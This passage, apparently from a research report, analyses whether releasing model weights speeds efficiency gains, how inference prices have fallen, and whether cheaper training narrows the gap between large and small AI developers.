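| Stable Diffusion, making pictures (open release, August 2022) | 6.9 GB graphics card | 4 GB card, undated; smartphone after ten months | One programmer; Google | Same weights; slower on the 4 GB card, usable on both |
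| Stable Diffusion, personalising | 24 GB with the text encoder | 16 GB without it; 12 GB card by October 2023 | Hugging Face; volunteers | Some loss if the text encoder stays untrained |
| LLaMA 7B (leak, March 2023) | About 22 GB of graphics memory | 4.5 GB within about a week; Raspberry Pi two days after that | Gerganov, then other volunteers | Small loss at 4 bits; usable on a laptop, not on the Pi |
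| Miqu (leak, January 2024) | Two 24 GB cards | Little change in memory; fine-tunes and merges within weeks | Volunteers | Unknown loss before the leak; usable at once |
| Grok-1 (open release, March 2024) | Eight H100s | 177 GB at 4.5 bits | Volunteers | Ran, but few people used it |
| DeepSeek-R1, small installations (open release, January 2025) | Eight H200s | Two H100s after one week | Unsloth | Loss poorly measured; slow for long reasoning |
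| DeepSeek-R1, data centres | Eight H200s | About 20 cents per million output tokens by May 2025, excluding prompts, on 96 H100s | DeepSeek; SGLang's developers | No loss; needs many users |
| Beam (open release, 2026) | 13 H100s for the weights | Four H100s at 4.5 bits | Calculation only | Depends on how well the model tolerates 4 bits |

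## Whether release itself causes the gains

Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 all became cheaper to run or adapt after their weights became public. This doesn't prove that publication was the cause, because prices have also fallen steeply for closed models. A million tokens from a model at GPT-3.5's level cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University figures quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The first price was for OpenAI's own model and the second was for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, both of which are closed. To credit release with the gains, one has to show that a released model becomes efficient faster than it would have if kept closed.

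### The argument and the "no moat" memo

The argument for a causal effect has four premises:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can change the model in ways that a service's customers cannot.
2. The version that becomes public leaves possible savings untaken.
3. Many people with modest hardware have reasons to look for those savings.
4. They publish what they find, and their improvements combine.

If all four hold, a released model attracts more work on its costs than its developer would do alone, so those costs fall faster.

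Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, made the best-known case for this view in an internal memo in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). An anonymous person shared it on a public Discord server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad stressed that the memo was one employee's opinion and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it. According to TechYes, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, later said he thought the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail.

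Sernau's best points are about how quickly people could experiment. For the most popular model sizes, a LoRA correction cost about $100 and took less than a day to train, so almost anyone with an idea could test it. He expected many quick rounds of improvement on small models to beat a few slow rounds on large ones. The corrections also stack, so one person can add instruction-following and others can then add dialogue or tool use. A company that trains a new model from scratch loses all the improvements people have made to the old one. Individuals could start working with leaked weights immediately because suing them was impractical, and they knew what improvements they wanted because they used the models themselves.

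The memo also compares two image generators from 2022. Stable Diffusion, whose weights were public, gained marketplaces, user interfaces and product integrations that OpenAI's closed DALL-E did not. This is the closest Sernau came to a controlled comparison, but it covers popularity and variety rather than efficiency. OpenAI has not published what DALL-E cost to run, so outsiders cannot tell which model's efficiency improved faster.

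His evidence for calling the best small models largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT was weak. It came from tests of human preference, in which one open model received 48.3% of the votes and ChatGPT 51.7%. Gudibande and colleagues showed soon afterwards that raters in such tests respond more to a confident style than to knowledge. His claims about the computing power needed to run the models are better supported. He wrote that people were running them on a Pixel 6 phone at five tokens a second, whereas the first reported run on that phone, on 13 March, took 26 seconds per token. If both figures are right, the speed rose 130-fold within weeks. A gain that large probably reflects how inefficiently the first attempt used the phone.

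### The developer holds the weights too

The first premise is true of a closed service's customers, who can't quantize, merge or freely fine-tune the model, but not of its developer, which has the weights, the training data and the original code. A closed developer can use quantization-aware training, or distill from the full probabilities, more easily than any outsider. It usually has more engineers, and it has a strong reason to cut costs because it pays for every token it serves.

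A company that serves millions of people from data centres has different goals from the volunteers who worked on LLaMA. It benefits from larger batches and faster links between chips, but gains little from fitting a large model onto a 24-gigabyte gaming card or running it without a graphics card, as the volunteers wanted to do. Release certainly made that work possible, since an outsider cannot compress GPT-4 and run it at home without its weights.

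Access to the weights is a much weaker reason to expect the cost per token in a data centre to fall faster after release. Outsiders would have to find savings that the developer's own staff miss. This is more likely with a small developer. Stability AI, for example, released Stable Diffusion for cards with 6.9 gigabytes of memory, and a single programmer made it run in 4 gigabytes.

### Savings that the developer has already taken

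Some developers now make most of the saving from quantization before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which leaves less for outsiders to save afterward. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model trained to work with its experts' weights stored at 4 bits. It takes up about 600 gigabytes, compared with 2,000 if its weights were stored at 16 bits.

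The size of the gain after release is therefore a poor measure of what release contributes. Suppose two developers each train a model with 100 billion parameters. One publishes it at 16 bits per weight, and within a week volunteers quantize it to 4.5 bits, shrinking it from 200 gigabytes to 56. The other does the same work before publication. Only the first model shows a 3.6-fold gain after release, though users end up with the same thing in both cases. A closed developer can also quantize its model before launch without telling anyone, and its customers would see no gain.

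One-off savings also matter less as time passes. If new models lower the price of a given ability fivefold each year, they lower it 25-fold in two years. An old model that became 3.6 times smaller shortly after its release can't keep up, however many people work on it.

### Who does the work, and on which models

Volunteers did much of the early work on LLaMA, but companies have made many of the later improvements. Unsloth compressed R1, and DeepSeek published the kernels that made it cheap to serve. The main free programs also depend on companies. Gerganov founded one, ggml.ai, in 2023 to support his work on llama.cpp and its underlying library. vLLM came from a university, but one of its leading contributors was Neural Magic, which Red Hat agreed to buy in 2024. There is little documentation of how much of either program's code company employees have written. A simple count of contributions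 would be misleading, because it would give a corrected typo the same weight as a new attention kernel.

This changes the third premise but doesn't refute it. Hosting companies improve vLLM because they can sell access to open-weight models, and they would have little to sell if every good model were closed. Release therefore still prompts the work, but the people doing it often have data centres, and their improvements suit data centres.

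The record also overrepresents models that many people wanted to use. Enthusiasts wrote about LLaMA day by day, while few people built on Grok-1, and a model that nobody tried to compress has no record of compression gains. An average over the famous cases therefore overstates the gains from an ordinary release.

Price data shows how strongly such selection can affect a result. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimated how the cost of running a benchmark at a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell 4.6× a year for open-weight models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them. For all open-weight models it fell only 1.2× a year, with a 90% interval from 0.6× to 2.4×, so it may not have fallen at all. These trends are across successive models, not within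 one model, but a list of successful releases has the same bias.

### Published methods help closed models as well

Outsiders publish much of what they find, and some of it can be combined. Sernau noted that the sum of several low-rank corrections can have a higher rank than any one of them. This is correct, but GPT-3's attention matrices are 12,288 wide, so reaching full rank would take at least 3,072 corrections of rank 4. Adaptations can also interfere with each other, and the combined efficiency gain is often smaller than the product of the individual gains.

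A correction fits only the weights it was trained on, which is a larger problem for Sernau's long-run prediction. When Meta published Llama 2 and then Llama 3, people who wanted the better base model had to retrain their adaptations. They could reuse the datasets and software, but not the accumulated changes to LLaMA's weights.

Closed developers can read the same publications. OpenAI can use an attention kernel or a quantization method that a university group has published, and Sernau himself pointed out that Meta could build improvements to LLaMA directly into its own products. Released models may therefore make closed ones cheaper too. If costs then fall equally fast for both, even a large effect of release would not show up in a comparison between them.

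The dates suggest that this effect is real but limited. LoRA appeared in 2021, and FlashAttention, GPTQ and speculative decoding in 2022, all before LLaMA leaked, so they did not need the leak. GPTQ's developers did need public weights, because they tested their method on OPT and BLOOM, two earlier open-weight models. QLoRA, AWQ and vLLM followed in 2023, and researchers tested them on LLaMA or models derived from it. Public weights gave researchers outside the large companies models to experiment on, which benefits the whole field and not only the released model.

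### How a leak differs from a licensed release

Sernau's point about individuals applies mainly to leaks. A hobbyist who downloads leaked weights runs little legal risk, but a hosting company that openly sold access to them might face a lawsuit. Large companies are also unlikely to assign engineers to a model they can't use in a product. A leak therefore leads mostly to the improvements hobbyists care about, such as lower memory use and new fine-tunes.

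A permissive licence attracts commercial hosts. R1's MIT licence let any host sell access to the model, which gave hosts a reason to compete on price and share the engineering work. The developer of a licensed model can also supply working code, documentation and corrections. LLaMA had an unusual advantage for a leaked model, because Meta had already published the code for running it and withheld only the weights. Miqu leaked only in compressed form.

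LoRA makes the distinction somewhat less clear, because people can share a correction without sharing the original weights. Sernau thought this made the correction independent of Meta's licence, though that was an engineer's reading of the law. Anyone who wants to use the correction still needs the original weights.

### The price of one model over time

If release makes a model cheaper to run, the price of a given open-weight model should fall faster than that of a given closed one. This is hard to test because developers of closed models almost never change the price of an existing model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their dataset.

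OpenAI instead lowered prices by introducing new models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives these prices for input text:

| Model | Date | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | $2 |

OpenAI's price fell 15-fold in 25 months, or 3.7× a year, while its models improved. According to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, GPT-4 itself still cost $30 over a year after its launch. OpenAI has not said how much of its savings came from running old weights more cheaply, from distillation or from new training, so GPT-4's constant price does not show that its running cost stayed the same.

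An open-weight model has no single price, because its developer and other hosts may charge different amounts depending on their speed, their hardware and the precision at which they store the weights. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* lists DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model, at $0.14 per million input tokens, 46% below its price at release. But Du gives $0.14 as its launch price in May 2024, so that cut is doubtful. A model's lowest price can also rise when cheap hosts stop offering it. Gundlach and colleagues saw this with some older models and left those increases out of their data.

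A much larger dataset suggests that the price of a given model changes little, whether the model is open-weight or closed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model from a given provider fell by only about 7% a year on average. This average combines open-weight and closed models, so open-weight prices may have fallen faster. If closed prices had stayed the same, open-weight prices would have fallen by about 13% a year with half of the listings, or about 24% with a quarter.

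Both rates are much smaller than the gains engineers reported for particular models, such as SGLang's fivefold increase in R1's output. Some of the difference could arise because Zhu's method starts comparing prices only in a listing's second month, when hosts may already have made most of the available savings. Hosts may also have kept the savings as profit or used them to offer faster answers. Still, posted prices provide no evidence that released models keep getting much cheaper to use month after month.

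### Prices across successive models

Most published price trends compare different models that reach the same score. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching a given model's performance fell between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the test and the performance level. The price of matching GPT-4's score on graduate-level science questions fell 40× a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

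In September 2026 Epoch AI published a slower estimate of 13× a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token, to allow for the long answers of reasoning models. In one of their examples, which involves only closed models, the cost of reaching a certain score on GPQA Diamond fell about 700-fold. OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, as the Portuguese technology site Pplware reports in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

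Gundlach and colleagues measured open-weight models separately. They multiplied each model's lowest available price by the number of tokens it used on a test, then estimated how fast that cost fell for a given score. The table shows the yearly fall in cost, with 90% intervals, for models that improved on earlier ones in score or price. The mathematics test is a mock version of AIME.

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
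|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models together | 5.3× (2.4–11.5×) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9×) |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× (2.2–9.6×) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3×) |
| Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9×) |

If release sped up efficiency gains, the open-weight prices should have fallen faster than the combined prices. They fell slightly more slowly on the science test and much more slowly on the mathematics test. The intervals overlap so much that open-weight prices could have fallen somewhat faster, but the data does not support that claim.

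The bottom row is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. They assume that competition keeps the price of an open-weight model close to cost because anyone can host it, and they divide out a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. The remaining fall, about 3× a year, is roughly 70% of the total on the science test and 48% on the mathematics test, measured in logarithms. Their broad definition of algorithmic progress includes better training data, distillation and new designs such as mixture of experts. Most of the progress could therefore come from developers training new models rather than from outsiders improving old weights.

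Zhu estimates a slower price decline across successive models. Adjusted for capability, the average price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7×, with estimates from 1.4× to 2.4× depending on the method. This average covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Epoch AI follows the cheapest model at each capability level. Prices fell in a few steps, as new models arrived. Zhu attributes about a third of the February 2025 step to R1, an open-weight model. The largest contributors to the other two big steps, in May and September, were the closed models GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano.

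The first version of Zhu's work, in August 2026, also reported a result for the price of a completed task. Zhu withdrew that result in the November revision because the available data can't show whether the price rose or fell. The tokens each model used per task were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and the calculation applied that number to all earlier months. The withdrawal does not contradict Epoch AI's 13× estimate, since Zhu's task data covers only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

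Open-weight models tend to be cheaper than closed ones at any one time. Gundlach and colleagues report that in November 2025, open-weight models were most of the best low-cost and medium-cost options on GPQA Diamond, while closed models had the highest scores. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post by the makers of a price index, puts the price difference at 81% on comparable platforms and reports that it has stayed fairly stable. A stable gap means that prices for the two groups fell at about the same rate. But the post gives too little detail to be strong evidence, and the gap may exist because developers who publish weights build cheaper models in the first place.

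### Why price is not cost

What a user pays for a task depends on four things:

price of a task = tokens used × (cost of a chip-hour ÷ tokens produced per chip-hour) × markup

The argument that release causes the gains is only about how many tokens are produced per chip-hour at a given quality. A price can fall tenfold without changing that number if the seller gives up profit, chips become cheaper, or a newer model needs fewer tokens.

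By DeepSeek's figures, the chips for its day of serving V3 and R1 cost about $87,000. Had it charged R1's list prices for all of that day's use, it would have earned $562,000, over six times as much. Its real income was lower because much of the use was free or discounted. Even so, the list price of an open-weight model was far above the cost of the computation, which weakens the assumption that competition quickly removes the difference.

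Closed models may carry larger markups. R1 launched at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1, R1's closest competitor. This 27-fold difference in price doesn't show that R1 was 27 times as efficient, because part of it may be markup. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's size or running cost, and o1 may have needed much more computation per token, so Du goes too far in concluding that the higher price reflected market power and not cost.

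Markups may also change over time. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. These rates equal 75× and 4.7× a year. The decline may slow because the first company to reach a level can charge extra until others catch up, although Emberson and Roodman did not test this. The slower rate is close to the 4.6× and 4.7× that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models, as one would expect if competition had removed the markup by then, but the match could also be a coincidence.

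Release may therefore lower the price of closed models without making any model more efficient. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* suggests that cheap open-weight models pushed down the prices of later closed ones around May 2024. Du finds that the price trend changed that month, when DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4o were both released. The statistical support is weaker than Du's p-value of 0.005 implies, because Du picked the date by searching for the strongest break. With the usual correction for such a search, the result falls slightly short of significance at the 5% level. The timing also doesn't show which company was responding to the other, since both models launched in the same month.

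### What would settle the question

The best test would be an experiment in which a developer with ten pairs of similar, finished models tossed a coin for each pair, published one model and served the other as a closed model for a year. It would assign equal numbers of its own engineers to both. Each month, independent testers would measure each model's cost per million tokens on the same chips with the same workload, and find the smallest machine that could run it at a useful speed. Both models would have to maintain their scores on a private set of questions, so that nobody could cut costs by accepting worse answers.

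Suppose the cost per million tokens fell from $1.00 to $0.25 for the published models and to $0.40 for the closed models. Comparing only the published models before and after release would suggest that release caused a fourfold gain. But the closed models' costs fell 2.5-fold without release, so release would have contributed a factor of 1.6. The developer would also have to record which outside methods it applied to the closed models, because those methods would make the effect of release look smaller than it was.

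No developer seems likely to run this experiment. A more realistic study could use models, such as Grok-1, that their developers kept closed for some time before publishing. Researchers could track serving costs for several months before and after publication to see whether they began to fall faster than those of a similar model that stayed closed. The timing of the release could still distort the result, since a company may publish a model just when its engineers stop working on it.

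Anyone with enough hardware could also run the same public weights with old and new versions of llama.cpp or vLLM on one machine, checking the quality of the answers each time. This would show how much cheaper those weights became to run after release. Choosing the models at random from all those released in a given year would remove the bias towards famous ones. Comparing them with closed models would still require serving-cost records that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep private.

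## Whether cheaper training closes the gap between large and small developers

A small developer that trains its own models instead of using published weights relies on falling training costs to narrow the gap, but those also help its largest competitors. Whether the gap closes depends on who gains more from each improvement and how much the remaining difference in performance is worth.

### The access effect and the performance effect

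Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked whether methods that need less data would let small companies catch up with those that own the largest datasets. Suppose a new method makes each training example as useful as two. A company can then match the old result with half the data (the access effect), or use all its data to get the result that used to take twice as much (the performance effect). The same method lets small companies match old results and large companies get better ones, so it doesn't necessarily help small companies catch up.

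Pilz and colleagues apply this reasoning to spending on training compute. They imagine a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and a capability that appears once a model passes some level of performance. As compute efficiency rises, the large investor reaches that level first, then the smaller company and finally the individual. By then the large investor's models perform well above it. Capabilities therefore spread, but the largest spenders keep reaching new ones first.

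The ranking follows from the assumptions that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time, that more money always buys more performance, and that nobody can use a model they didn't train. Pilz and colleagues drew their performance curves only as illustrations and did not estimate the slopes, so the curves don't show how large the lead would be.

### A hundredfold difference in compute

Suppose a large developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one with 10²⁴, and better methods cut the compute needed for any result threefold each year. At that rate, the compute needed falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years, and the small developer can then match the large one's first result. By then, 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what 10²⁸ would have achieved with the original methods, so the large developer is still ahead by a factor of 100. The small developer stays 4.2 years behind as long as both budgets stay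 the same.

Large developers' budgets have grown. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of running models, so they are only a rough guide to training budgets.

If the large developer's training compute grows 3× a year, it uses 10²⁸ FLOP after 4.2 years, equivalent to 10³⁰ FLOP with the original methods. By then the small developer has reached the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the ratio between them has grown from 100 to 10,000. The small developer reaches the large developer's year-t result in year 4.2 + 2t, so each year of progress adds a year to the delay.

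This assumes the small developer never raises its budget. If its compute also grew 3× a year, the ratio would stay at 100 and the delay would be 2.1 years. A developer that learns from the leader's published methods or trains on its outputs may also catch up faster than 3× a year.

### Ceilings, markets and private methods

Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to shrink where performance has a ceiling, because the access effect continues there but the performance effect stops. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a large budget no longer buys a noticeably better one. A practical ceiling can also come before the technical one. For example, a device that responds to ten spoken commands gains nothing from recognising rare words.

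Cheaper training can also widen the gap when a product has to reach a performance threshold. Tucker and colleagues point out that driverless cars will become a mass product only once they exceed some level of performance. If an improvement lifts just one or two companies over that level, the market becomes more concentrated.

Even if performance reaches a ceiling and competitors catch up, the leader may keep its customers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it inconvenient to switch to an equally good competitor. In direct contests, such as financial trading or lawsuits, a very small advantage may be enough to win. Large companies can also earn more from the same improvement. Tucker and colleagues note that a 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users.

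The assumption that all developers get the same improvements is also doubtful. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. If a leader keeps its best methods private, its lead grows by more than its budget alone would produce.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. In their analysis, compute accounted for 80–90% of the best models' performance. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, far more than any estimated gain from better methods.

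Methods mattered much more for small models. The compute major developers needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to that fall. This suggests that private methods do more to make small models efficient than to keep a leading developer ahead.

The evidence is weakest for the companies that matter most to this question. Mertens and colleagues' estimates imply that OpenAI used compute about 10 times as efficiently as a typical small developer and Anthropic about nine times, but neither advantage is statistically significant. The compute figures for large closed models are also unofficial estimates. Even if the figure for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute would still account for most of the improvement since Llama 2, assuming the same estimated benefit per unit of compute.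 The study leaves out reasoning models, whose developers may have more methods to keep secret.

Some improvements may also favour developers with large budgets even if they aren't kept secret. This would happen if the gains from better methods grow with scale, as small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

### The meek-models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Pilz and colleagues'. They argue that "meek" models, trained or run on small budgets, will approach the best ones because additional compute buys less and less. They use a version of the Chinchilla law:

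L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the floor. The table applies this formula to the two developers above, with methods improving 3× a year for both:

| Large developer's compute | Year | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Difference | Ratio of losses above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either case | 0 | 1.904 | 1.800 | 0.104 | 2.0 |
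| Constant | 4.2 | 1.800 | 1.749 | 0.051 | 2.0 |
| Constant | 8.4 | 1.749 | 1.724 | 0.025 | 2.0 |
| Growing 3× a year | 4.2 | 1.800 | 1.724 | 0.076 | 4.2 |
| Growing 3× a year | 8.4 | 1.749 | 1.706 | 0.043 | 8.5 |

If both developers' budgets stay constant, the difference in loss between their models halves every 4.2 years, even though the large developer still has 100 times as much compute. The difference in loss also shrinks if the large developer's compute grows 3× a year, even when it reaches a million times the small developer's.

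Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's own example compares a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. The difference in loss grows at first, because the two start out equal, and is greatest after

t = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a)] / (α × ln g_i)

years. Here g_h is the yearly gain from hardware (1.4×), g_a the gain from algorithms (2.8×), g_i the growth in spending (3.6×) and α the exponent 0.155. The result is 3.3 years, when the difference is about 0.20. After ten years it is down to 0.09, although the large developer now spends about $340 million per model.

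The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With the lower value that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the peak comes after roughly ten years. Growth in spending matters less. If that growth stops after five years, the difference in loss hardly changes, because by then the large developer gains little from additional compute.

### Whether small differences in loss matter

The argument holds only if small differences in loss mean small differences in usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues support this with scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. The scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so a large developer's advantage on the test grows and then disappears. However, their curve levels off at 80%, the highest score in their data, so part of the convergence comes from the test's ceiling.

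They also calculate how much human-written text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. This number rises as models converge, which they take as support for their argument. But for the two developers in the table, it rises only from 25 to 106 tokens after 8.4 years with constant budgets, so an ideal observer could still distinguish the models using a single paragraph. People are much worse at this, and MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the argument, predicts that users will find it increasingly hard to notice a difference.

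In long tasks, though, small differences can add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, any error is fatal and accuracy stays constant, then the longest task it completes with probability s has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of success, a model that is 99% accurate can manage 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage 693. On a test of single steps, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher.

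Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. Even the best dropped below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

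Real tasks differ from the formula because models can correct errors and their accuracy does not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues found that a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Using a larger model did not solve this problem, but having the model reason before each answer did. The experiment uses one artificial task, but it shows that a test of short questions can miss a large difference in reliability.

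The gap between the two developers on long tasks depends on how errors per step vary with loss, which nobody has established. If errors are proportional to the loss above the floor, then with constant budgets the small developer's model always makes twice as many errors per step, and the large developer's model can always handle tasks about twice as long. If the large developer's compute instead grows 3× a year, its advantage in task length rises to about fourfold and then eightfold, even though the difference in loss shrinks. So if errors are proportional to loss in this way, the meek-models argument holds for single questions but not for long tasks.

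Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson themselves name several exceptions. A rare but important skill, such as arithmetic, affects few tokens and so barely changes the average loss. In competitive games, a slightly better player may win most of the time. Their formula describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, but reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach it skills that text lacks. This last exception has become more important as developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning.

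They call their historical data inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models overall. But when they used parameter count as a stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. Prices are also a poor measure of training budgets, because a cheap model may have been trained using an expensive one.

### Why cheaper training may raise spending

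If efficiency gains led large developers to spend less, the gap in compute would shrink. In an essay published soon after DeepSeek-R1's release, Epoch AI argues that these developers are more likely to spend more. Better methods make large training runs more rewarding, and cheaper AI services attract more customers, including some who would otherwise pay for human labour.

Whether total spending on AI rises when it gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy, which measures how strongly they switch when relative prices change. Spending on AI rises relative to other spending whenever the elasticity is above one. Suppose the price of AI falls to a third. With an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 5.2 times as much AI and spend 1.7 times as much on it, relative to other things. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.7 times as much and spend 42%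 less, again in relative terms.

Computer spending as a share of the economy grew from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined while prices continued to fall. Epoch AI suggests that most people eventually had the computers they wanted. AI spending could follow the same pattern if AI stays at the level of a good chatbot. If AI can replace workers, the potential market is far larger, since wages make up about 60% of the US economy and computing hardware about 0.6%.

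The essay's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. This disproves the claim that efficiency gains always reduce spending, but it does not show that the gains caused the increase, because investors may have been responding to more useful products.

A rebound in spending would widen the gap only if the money went mainly to large developers. The effect on the gap also depends on the kind of improvement. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3's new methods should help even the largest training runs, while distillation mostly helps developers that are catching up. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Unlike a small independent developer, a company with other profitable businesses can spend more than its AI income allows.

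### Having a capability and being able to use it

Pilz and colleagues treat a capability as something an actor gets by training a good enough model. That definition works less well for reasoning models and agents, which may need a lot of compute for every task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Someone who gets the weights for free still has to pay for that compute, so cheap training or free weights are worth less to anyone who wants to use the model on a large scale.

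More inference compute can instead help a small developer on a few valuable tasks. Ord cites research in which ten times as much inference compute improved results as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute. At those rates, the developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could make up for its hundredfold disadvantage by using between 100 and 16,000 times as much inference compute on each answer. An answer that normally costs one cent would cost between $1 and $160. A developer could afford that for one important proof but not for a service with millions of users. The gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so the upper end of that range may be unattainable. The method works best where answers are easy to check.

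The cost of running models may not hold small actors back for long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly. That is a good reason to expect today's expensive capabilities to become affordable, but the newest ones may still be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues' study of prices found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

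The cost per task can rise because a model needs more compute for the same work or because it takes on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two causes. An agent that uses $50 of compute to replace a week of work is cheap, even if a chatbot's answers used to cost a cent each.

The number of agents an actor can run matters as much as how good each one is. Epoch AI estimates that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with leading models, or billions with efficient open ones. Someone with a millionth of that memory could run only 33 to 171 of the leading agents, and so could do far less than a large company using the same models. A chip shortage would widen this gap. Epoch AI expects that a shortage would raise the price of the best models and push ordinary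 users towards smaller ones, though it also expects those smaller models to match today's best quickly.

### An experiment with fixed budgets

Pilz and colleagues accept that rapidly diminishing returns would act much like a ceiling, so the disagreement is about how quickly the value of extra compute falls. An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would train one model with 10²² FLOP and another with 10²⁴, using the methods and data available in 2022, then repeat this with the methods and data of 2024 and 2026. They would not train any of the models on a stronger model's outputs. At the earlier rate of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, each pair would cost about $2 million.

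If methods improve 3× a year, the loss formula predicts that the difference in loss between the two models shrinks from 0.21 with the 2022 methods to 0.11 with those of 2026. Researchers would find the longest task that each model completes half the time, using unpublished tasks of many lengths so that neither model completes them all. They would give both models the same dollar budget per task. If the larger model handled tasks four times as long with the 2022 methods but only slightly longer ones with the 2026 methods, the meek-models argument would be right about useful work as well as loss. If it still handled tasks four times as long, the shrinking difference in loss would be a poor guide to the value of a larger budget.

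## How long frontier capabilities take to reach open models and home computers

Another way to measure the gap between leading developers and everyone else is by how long people wait before they can download a model as good as one that already exists. For a given score on a given test, there are two lags:

- The open-model lag runs from the release of the first model of any kind to reach the score until the release of the first open-weight model to reach it.
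- The home-computer lag starts on the same date but runs until the release of the first model that reaches the score and fits on one consumer graphics card.

The home-computer lag is at least as long as the open-model lag, because nobody can run a model at home without its weights.

In data Epoch AI collected in September 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. K3 came out on 16 July 2026. The first model to score at least that much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the open-model lag at K3's score was 4.4 months. (This lag and the other single-model ECI lags below are differences between release dates, not Epoch AI's own estimates.) At first, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's service. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot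 planned to publish the weights on 27 July, which would make the lag 4.7 months.

Such figures give the age of the closed models that open ones now match, but they don't show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead. By 1 September 2026, no open-weight model in the data had matched the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, so the lag at that score was already over four months and still growing.

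### One model, four lags

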